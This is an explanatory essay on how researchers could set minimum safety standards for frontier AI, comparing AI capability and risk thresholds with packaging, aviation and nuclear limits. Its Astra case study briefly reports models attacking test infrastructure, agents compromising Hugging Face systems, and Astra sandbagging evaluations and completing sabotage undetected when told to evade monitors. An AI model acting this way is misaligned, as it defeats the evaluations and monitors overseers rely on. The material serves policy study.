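# Minimum Safety Standards for AI Systems: How Researchers Could Agree on What Is Adequate

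## What a minimum safety standard for AI consists of

A minimum safety standard for AI is a rule that sets the least a developer must show about an AI system before training it further, using it or releasing it. Every developer the rule covers must meet this minimum, and any of them may adopt a stricter standard. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because people fear these models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons or escape human oversight.

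The rule has to specify what must be shown, who must show it, and how convincingly, which is easy to overlook. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 either that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that further testing would reveal dangerous levels of ability. When such doubt remains, a model can go ahead without extra protection if the rule requires it only after a test demonstrates the ability, but has to wait if the rule requires protection unless a test rules the ability out.

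### The parts of a standard

A standard specifies the systems it covers, the triggering condition that brings its obligations into force, and the obligations themselves. It also sets a measurement procedure for finding out whether a system meets those obligations, and a pass criterion that separates adequate results from inadequate ones. Someone then has to judge whether the system passes.

The U.S. standard for child-resistant packaging, such as the cap on a medicine bottle, has all of these parts and makes them unusually explicit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) administers the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, which covers household substances. The trigger is a finding by the agency that a substance could seriously harm a child under five who opened the package, and that suitable packaging is feasible. The obligation is to sell the substance in a package that young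 children find hard to open and adults find easy. CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* give the pass criterion: at least 85% of the children tested must fail to open the package in five minutes, at least 80% must fail over the full ten, and at least 90% of adults must open it within five minutes, then open and properly close a second one within one minute.

Those percentages would mean little without a fixed test procedure. CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) prescribes groups of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, tested in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. The children try to open the package for five minutes. The tester then opens a demonstration package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. Anyone who follows the protocol can run the test. The manufacturer certifies its own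 product, and the agency does not approve packages in advance.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI have the same parts, but their contents are very different. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The rules presume that a model poses "systemic risk," which triggers the chapter, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A commentary on the *AI Act Documents* website urges the Commission to update that figure and to explore triggers based on what models can do. Under the chapter, providers must run a risk management process before each major deployment decision, secure their models and report serious incidents. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown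 University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard for risk management that goes far beyond current industry practice.

Under the Code's fourth commitment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to proceed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code lets them express risk as a word such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or a numerical estimate. Two providers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on equally risky models and both comply. The Code sets minimum requirements for the process but leaves the acceptable result largely to the company. Under a standard for child-resistant packaging, by contrast, a bottle that 30% of children can open fails regardless of who makes it.

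When each company uses private tests to check itself against a common safety floor, outsiders cannot tell whether two companies are meeting the same requirement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines harmonization as a common floor together with a shared measurement procedure.

### Threats, thresholds and what remains

A standard for AI needs some account of what could go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a simple case: criminal groups with moderate resources use AI to collect email addresses at small and medium-sized firms, write malicious software and compose convincing phishing messages, and so carry out more ransomware attacks with a higher rate of success. That is a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system adds. (In cybersecurity the term has an older and nearly opposite meaning,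 the threats that a system faces from outside.)

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which developers or regulators judge that a model needs stronger safeguards. In the ransomware case, it might be the ability to produce working malware for someone who could not write it alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) caution in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that some practitioners count the matching safeguards as part of the threshold, while others mean the ability alone. The survey uses "red line" only for an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

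Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, limiting who has access, monitoring use, or securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Crossing a capability threshold usually works as a trigger, and the pass criterion then applies to the residual risk, so a model can cross the threshold and still meet the standard.

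Many developers prefer to talk about marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because the same system can look harmless compared with competitors' models and alarming compared with human performance.

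### Passing a dangerous system and failing a safe one

A standard can wrongly pass a dangerous system or wrongly fail a safe one. With a fixed amount of evidence, moving the pass mark to make one error less likely makes the other more likely.

The CPSC's child test deals with this by testing more children when the result is close. If three or fewer of the first 50 children open the package within five minutes, it passes on that count, and if eleven or more do, it fails. Any number in between sends the tester to another 50 children, up to a total of 200, at which point 30 openings pass and 31 fail. The middle band makes wrong decisions on the first group less likely. On a binomial estimate, a package that one child in four can open passes outright on the first group about 0.05% of the time, and a package that one child in ten can open fails outright about 1% of the time. With a single cut-off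 at 15% of the same 50 children, those figures would be about 5% and 12%. The estimate assumes that the children's results are independent, which is only roughly true because they sit in pairs and may watch each other.

This kind of accuracy costs money. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) records that when the agency revised its adult test, commenters warned that packages near the 90% mark could wrongly pass or wrongly fail. The staff proposed testing up to 400 adults in doubtful cases, but many commenters objected to the burden on industry, and the agency went back to a single panel of 100.

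How far a standard should lean toward caution depends on what each mistake costs. Let D be the cost of passing a dangerous system, S the cost of holding back a safe one, and p the probability, given the evidence, that the system is dangerous. Holding it back has the lower expected cost when

p × D > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > S / (S + D).

If passing a dangerous system does 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, any probability of danger above 1% justifies the delay. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the probability has to exceed one half. Nobody can measure these quantities well for frontier AI, and S, the harm from delaying a safe system, is not zero, because doctors or network defenders might have used the delayed model. The formula still shows why two people who interpret a test result the same way can disagree about whether the system should pass.

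One response to the uncertainty is a safety margin, which sets the maximum permitted risk below the level that would be unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU Code requires a margin to allow for gains in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything it could do, and safeguards that users get around. Companies' own thresholds often don't include one.

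A wide margin or a large sample doesn't help much, though, if the test measures the wrong thing. Before the 1995 revision, the CPSC's adult panel consisted of people aged 18 to 45, who had five minutes to open and close a package. Among 800 people in the same age range, between 22% and 64% found packages that passed this test difficult to use, depending on the design. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left caps off at home, and 42% of them gave difficulty as the reason. In a study of about 2,000 accidental drug ingestions by children, 18% of the reclosable containers had a loose or missing cap beforehand. The agency switched to a panel aged 50 to 70 and added the one-minute trial to exclude the harder designs.

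By then, the packaging law had significantly reduced childhood poisonings. But a pass on the old test was evidence about one encounter in a test room, and little evidence of what a tired parent would do with the cap a month later. Anyone who took a pass as proof of safety at home had false assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety that the evidence behind a pass does not support.

### What counts as agreement

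A minimum is meant to bind everyone, so researchers need some idea of what counts as agreeing on one. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 2: "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an important part of the concerned interests, and the process must try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. The ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules for writing international standards, likewise require that substantial objections be resolved.

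Under this definition, a lone dissenter cannot block a standard, but a large majority is not enough to carry one. If most academics and governments favored a pass mark and the leading developers kept opposing it on a substantive point, there would be no consensus. Each important group also has some power to hold a text back, and weakening the requirement is often the easiest way to remove an objection. A standard can therefore be acceptable to the parties without being adequate.

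Committees have a further weakness, which is that rank, reputation and employer can affect what people are willing to say. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to remove some of that pressure. A typical study runs like this:

1. The organizers choose a panel of experts, write the questions and decide in advance what will count as agreement, for instance 75% of the panel endorsing a statement.
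2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The other members never learn who gave which answer.
3. The organizers send everyone a summary with the typical answer, the spread and the anonymous reasons, including those of people far from the middle.
4. Each expert answers again, and may revise the first answer or keep it.
5. The organizers repeat the cycle until the panel reaches the agreed mark, the answers stop moving or the planned rounds run out. They then report the remaining disagreement along with the result.

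Suppose the panel is asked what share of attempts to get around a model's refusals a safeguard must stop before release, and most members answer 99%. One member points out that attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In the next round, other members may raise their figure because of this argument, without knowing whether a famous professor or a doctoral student made it.

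This kind of convergence is some evidence that people have learned from each other, but it can also happen because they want to be near the middle, and a different panel might converge on a different answer. It also isn't consensus in the sense used for standards, since a panel can reach 75% agreement even if none of the developers on it agree. An ordinary survey is less informative still. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, and the 166 who took part rated their agreement with up to 98 statements in a single round. The results show what those experts thought in autumn 2024, but not which disagreements would have remained if they had exchanged reasons.

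### From Seoul to the present

Much of the current effort to agree on limits for frontier AI took shape at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made voluntary commitments there. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. A company is to develop or deploy a model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below its thresholds. The next day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the following summit, in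 France.

The company commitments did not specify what a threshold should measure. A threshold could be based on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, and the frameworks that companies later published differ in which of these they use. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had published a generally accepted set of thresholds. That July, Anterola and colleagues found that thresholds still differed substantially and that third parties had difficulty checking them. Six companies have since made a voluntary pledge to the White House to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

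Researchers who want a common minimum standard disagree about which part to set first. Some want a numerical limit on risk, so that a developer would have to show that the probability and severity of harm stay below a stated figure. Others would set capability thresholds and attach particular safeguards to each, because they think testers can observe abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. A third group would require a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use and reviewers look for flaws in the argument. A more cautious group would first agree on how to test systems, and set pass marks only once different laboratories' results are comparable. A fifth group wants a few absolute requirements that apply regardless of a model's benefits or safeguards.

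## The case for a numerical limit on risk

Regulators of airliners and nuclear plants accept that disasters can happen and set numerical limits on how often. Some researchers want a minimum standard for AI to do the same, for example by requiring that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a hundred people be at most one in a thousand. Such a limit is attractive because it applies to the harm itself. Test scores and safeguards matter only because of what they imply about harm, which people can misjudge.

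### What the industrial limits count

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies possible failures of an airliner's systems by how severe their effects would be. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or lower. For conditions that could kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about one in ten million.

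The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

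Such a rate is hard to confirm by observation, because it would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure of that kind to be 95% confident that the true rate was so low. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. If a component fails once in 100,000 flight-hours, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed, both will be out of action about once in a billion flight-hours. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Partly for that reason, the rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

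The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) instead measures risk as a person's chance of dying in a given year. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, a risk to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For workers, the upper figure is 1 in 1,000. An individual's risk can be tiny even where one accident could kill thousands, so the draft also sets boundaries for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for the whole site. The approach goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did in HSE (1988).

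The aviation and nuclear figures look far apart mainly because the units differ. At one accident per 10 million flight hours, someone who flies 100 hours a year has about a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being in an accident caused by a system failure. That risk would fall between the two boundaries on the nuclear scale.

### Rules for the region between

A nuclear risk between the two numerical boundaries is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). UK law imposes that duty at every level of risk. The boundaries have no legal status, but inspectors use them to decide where to focus their attention.

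Under the usual ALARP test, as given in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an operator may stop reducing risk once the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a measure costs £1.5 million and would prevent harm valued at £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison rejects it, but ALARP probably requires it. If it cost £100 million, the operator could refuse. It is unclear where the line falls between those sums. According to guidance from UKOPA (2025), the association of UK onshore pipeline operators, HSE insists on gross disproportion but doesn't define "gross", though it suggests looking at comparable cases.

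European railways have a different rule, which French engineers call *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, though it may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. The existing system is the benchmark, so nobody has to put a value on a life or decide how much risk is acceptable in general.

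These rules can give different results for the same design. Suppose an existing system exposes each user to a risk of death of 5 in 100,000 a year and its replacement to 3 in 100,000, and a cheap extra part would lower the replacement's risk to 1 in 100,000. Without the part, the replacement meets a fixed ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and is safer than the old system, but it fails ALARP. If its risk were 8 in 100,000 and no affordable change could reduce it, the replacement would meet the ceiling and satisfy ALARP but fail the comparison with the old system.

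AI regulators could apply ALARP without estimating risk only when a safeguard is very cheap. A safeguard that halves a risk is worth twice as much when the risk is twice as large, so anyone weighing an expensive one needs some idea of the total risk. The railway rule requires an older system with a safety record, which railways have from decades of accident statistics. The obvious comparator for a frontier model is the previous model, but perhaps nobody has established how safe that model is, and choosing the comparator reopens the dispute over marginal risk.

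### Informing decisions without settling them

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold could be that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

Supporters of a numerical limit argue partly that it would make standards consistent across risks. The same unit, such as expected deaths, can apply to biological and cyber risks, whereas a company that sets separate capability thresholds for each may accidentally allow very different levels of danger. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe specific safeguards, developers remain free to find cheaper or better ones as the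 technology changes.

But Koessler and colleagues don't want the limit to decide releases on its own, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They would mainly use it to set capability thresholds. A regulator, or failing that the company, would set the limit. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level of ability would become the threshold that testers check models against. In 2024 companies seemed to set capability thresholds mostly by asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the ability have no access to the model.

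Even in this indirect role, the estimate is one consideration among several. A company with good reason to distrust the estimate might keep a capability threshold that appears too lax according to it. Exceeding the risk limit could also affect a release directly, by obliging the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates more weight if estimation improved.

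Mature industries do something similar. The FAA treats its probabilities as guidelines, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. ONR tells inspectors that its risk framework is not in itself a basis for recommending particular actions.

### Where the estimate would come from

The usual starting point is expected harm. For one route to harm over one year,

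expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. The harm that an AI system adds is the difference between the situations with and without it:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀).

A model could raise any of the three terms by drawing in new attackers, making attacks more likely to succeed, or making each successful attack more harmful. Anterola and colleagues add up this difference across attack routes to propose thresholds for misuse. They too say that the calculation does not determine whether a model should be released.

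*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for filling in the terms. A later workshop paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), counts it among the few publications that the field now builds on.

Analysts first choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities in cybersecurity alone, so they keep a small set that are plausible, have precedents or are likely to change with AI. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), selected nine.

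In the second step they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages an attack must complete, and the damage. They multiply the probabilities of stages that must all succeed. Where attackers have alternatives, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all of them fail. Suppose a gang can break into a company through a phishing email (probability 0.3) or a software flaw (0.2), independently of each other. Its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If it then has a 0.5 chance of spreading through the network and a 0.1 chance of extracting a ransom, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.022. Narrow stages are easier to estimate than broad ones, but experts may picture different attacks when estimating them, and the combined figure may then not match any attack that could happen.

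The baseline, which is the risk with little or no use of AI, comes third. The analysts estimate it from historical rates and incident reports, and an expert reviews the estimate. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with comparatively good records.

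The fourth step is to pick indicators of what an AI model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standardized sets of tasks. The analysts rank the benchmarks by difficulty and avoid those on which the best models already score near the maximum, since these scores no longer distinguish between models.

The fifth and most laborious step is connecting the indicators to the risk. Experts consider a task and estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage of the attack if it had access to a model for which this was the hardest task it could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty per quantity. Using a variant of the Delphi method, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies in the range, then revises these after a group discussion. One scenario can take up to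 a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and few people do. The team therefore also tried having a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates aligned closely with those of one of two groups of human experts.

In the last step, a computer turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions. It then repeatedly draws one value from each distribution and calculates the resulting harm. The spread of results gives estimates of the form "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in damage per year", which a regulator can compare with a limit.

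Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total where rare, enormous events account for much of the harm. It treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. It also does not produce a combined figure for all scenarios. This matters for a minimum standard because a limit on total risk has to be divided among scenarios, as the aviation figure is among failure conditions. Koessler and colleagues recount that U.S. rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and now have a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined.

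### An invented example

Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.0005 chance of success. A new model would raise that chance to 0.0015 and leave the number of attempts unchanged. The standard allows a model to add at most one successful attack per 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. These figures are made up.

Without the model, there would be 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 successes a year, or one in a century. With it, there would be 0.03, or about one every 33 years. The model adds 0.02 a year, which is 20 times the limit. The other rows of the table show what happens if the analysts overestimated some of the inputs tenfold.

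| Assumptions | Attempts a year | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Added successes a year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Attempts ten times lower | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Attempts and both chances ten times lower | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts would not change the verdict, but tenfold errors in both the number of attempts and the chances of success would reverse it. In every row the model triples the chance of success, so a rule about proportional increases would treat the three cases alike. This is why Koessler and colleagues want limits in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

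A regulator who is unsure which row is right can still reach a verdict by weighting the rows by probability. Even with a probability of only 5% on the first row and 95% on the last, the regulator should expect about 0.0012 added successes a year, which is over the limit. The verdict also depends on how many scenarios the limit covers. If it had to cover ten such scenarios equally, each would be allowed 0.0001 a year, and the model would fail even if the last row were right.

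The example leaves out h. If each success killed 1,000 people, the first row would amount to 20 expected deaths a year, the same as 20 separate accidents that each kill one person. Some regulators consider the single disaster worse. The Dutch nuclear limit allows only a hundredth of the probability when the number of deaths is ten times higher. A standard that reflects this view has to state probability and severity separately, because their product can be the same for one large disaster and many small accidents.

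### Invented precision

An obvious objection is that nobody knows where the 20 and the 0.0005 would come from. Most of the catastrophes feared from AI have few or no past cases to count, and attackers, unlike valves and pumps, adapt to defenses. The arithmetic can make a guess look like a measurement. It also lets a company that wants to release its model make many small optimistic assumptions. If the chance of success in the example were the product of the probabilities of four stages, halving each probability and the number of attempts would cut the result by a factor of 32, and the first estimate would drop below the limit.

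Aviation practice partly supports this objection. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews or maintenance workers. It exempts certain evacuation equipment from its probability rule because too many things can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. For complex, highly integrated systems, which nobody can test in every state, it relies heavily on disciplined development and checking. Misuse of frontier AI involves both unpredictable people and software that is more opaque than any cockpit software.

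Supporters of numerical limits reply that people still make the judgment even when they don't write it down. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. If a company released the model in the example because it scored below some mark on a test, it could be accepting 0.02 added attacks a year or 0.0002, without having tried to find out which. The other criteria also rely on a similar unstated judgment. Someone has to decide what counts as a "gross" disproportion under ALARP, which old system to use for comparison under the railway rule, and what counts as "moderate" in a company's own risk matrix.

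Written figures at least let critics see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their chances of success or the damage. The figures can also be shown publicly to be wrong. Murray and colleagues describe a risk model that predicts ten times the baseline damage when no such increase appears in the statistics. Someone then has to review the model, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. Checking predictions against statistics works for common crimes such as ransomware, but much less well for rare attacks. At a rate of 0.03 successful attacks a year, there is an 86% chance of seeing none in five years. At 0.01 a year the chance is 95%, so five years without a successful attack would hardly distinguish the two rates.

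The reply seems right that every criterion contains a judgment about acceptable risk. But a number doesn't necessarily improve that judgment, and could make it worse when a release depends on the result. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors, some from outside the company, estimate different stages of an attack so that nobody can steer the total, and having regulators check the result. Another precaution is to claim less precision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that quantitative estimates are not always feasible and describes a semi-quantitative approach that attaches numbers to qualitative ratings. In the example, an honest analyst might report only that the added rate is between 0.0002 and 0.02. The standard would then need a rule for who has the burden of proof when the range includes the limit.

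Better estimates of risk would not settle where the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the figure, because most of the people at risk are outside the companies.

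For now, a numerical limit on risk is more useful for setting capability thresholds than for judging whether a developer's own risk estimate is low enough. To set a threshold from a limit, people have to state how much risk they are accepting. Testing developers' estimates against a limit is easier to justify where there are enough incidents to correct those estimates, as there may be for some kinds of cybercrime.

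## The case for capability thresholds tied to safeguards

The safety frameworks that AI companies have published mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do. The companies promise that if a model has a given capability, then certain safeguards will be in place, usually before release and sometimes before further training. These promises are known as if-then commitments. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit METR, METR proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September of that year.

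The main advantage of capability thresholds is that testers can observe an ability before anyone uses it to do harm. For example, a laboratory can test whether a model can break into a copy of a well-defended computer system. It would take more than a few years to confirm that the model had raised the rate of some attack from once a century to once every 33 years.

The design also places few requirements on harmless systems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model as acceptable to develop and release if it reaches none of the listed capability levels. A trigger based on training compute, such as the EU's, can include a large harmless model and exclude a small dangerous one.

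People who disagree about the future can also accept the same conditional rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a beginner make a weapon loses nothing by agreeing to strict safeguards for a model that can. Because the rule exists before the model does, developers know roughly which safeguards they will have to build.

### One threshold from warning to release

The fullest public example is OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be covered, a danger must be plausible, measurable and severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

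OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For cyberattacks, the danger at the Critical level is that a single actor could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Under its own rule, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

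The warning comes when a model reaches a score on automated tests, set in advance, that suggests it may have crossed a threshold. Because attackers will try hard, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools. If the results leave doubt, experts and outside evaluators can investigate further. A group of company leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior management, which decides. A board committee oversees the decision.

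OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. OpenAI therefore placed the burden of proof on showing that Astra was safe, and did not wait for proof that it was dangerous.

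OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a partial halt. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, but some Astra training continued in environments that met the new requirements. The threshold was one reason for the pause. Another was that OpenAI was tightening its security after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had recently compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is therefore hard to tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed the company.

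OpenAI published the full evaluation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

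The safeguards had to cover malicious users as well as a model acting on its own. In a set of jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. At first, only a small group of testers would have access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also tempted both models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Automated monitors check the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

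OpenAI judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra on 3 September. On the same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

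The "if" half of the rule worked fairly well here, since the tests revealed the ability before release and the company accepted costly delays. The "then" half was much looser. OpenAI's framework calls for an efficacy threshold for every safeguard, but the September announcement gives only the 91.5%, not a figure that Astra had to reach. At that rate, the other layers have to stop about one request in twelve, and attackers can try again.

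In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, and eleven days after the warning it was still promising a revision. It published its account of the safeguards needed for release at the same time as its verdict that Astra had them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case gives this objection considerable support.

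### The same danger in three frameworks

Companies' thresholds can be compared more closely for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, which have no row in Anthropic's current table of thresholds. All three leading developers have a threshold for a model that helps non-experts with these weapons.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company was applying its thresholds to Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026. In the table, Google DeepMind's trigger uses the wording of version 3.0, which METR reproduces, and its obligations come from version 3.1.

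| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the trigger describes | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The model gives them "uplift in reference scenarios" that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale" |
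| Comparison | None stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the company must do | Keep filters at least as robust as its first ones, control exemptions, keep testing for jailbreaks and secure the weights | Meet its "High" standard for security, and for safeguards against misuse before external release | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release, with a safety case, and secure the weights adequately |

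Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers using a weapon as well as making one, whereas OpenAI's trigger covers only making one. A model that helped a beginner produce a toxin but not disperse it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. The terms "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" also require judgment, and two careful testers could disagree about all of them.

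### Ability and added harm

Google DeepMind's trigger refers to harm, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's refer to what a person could do with the model. OpenAI's also compares this with what the person could do without the model, but that is still a comparison of ability. Applying Google DeepMind's wording literally also requires considering how many people would try to cause harm and what other obstacles they would face.

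An invented case shows how one model can cross the first kind of threshold and not the second. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory work for a weapon from 2% to 10%. Most testers would call that significant help, so the model crosses the ability threshold. But suppose that only one group tries every ten years, and that a group that completes the laboratory work has just a 1% chance of getting through the remaining steps without being caught. The model then adds

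0.1 × (0.10 − 0.02) × 0.01 = 0.00008

successful attacks a year. If the added-harm threshold is 0.0001 a year, the model stays below it. If the number of attempts doubles, the figure becomes 0.00016 and the model crosses the threshold without having changed at all.

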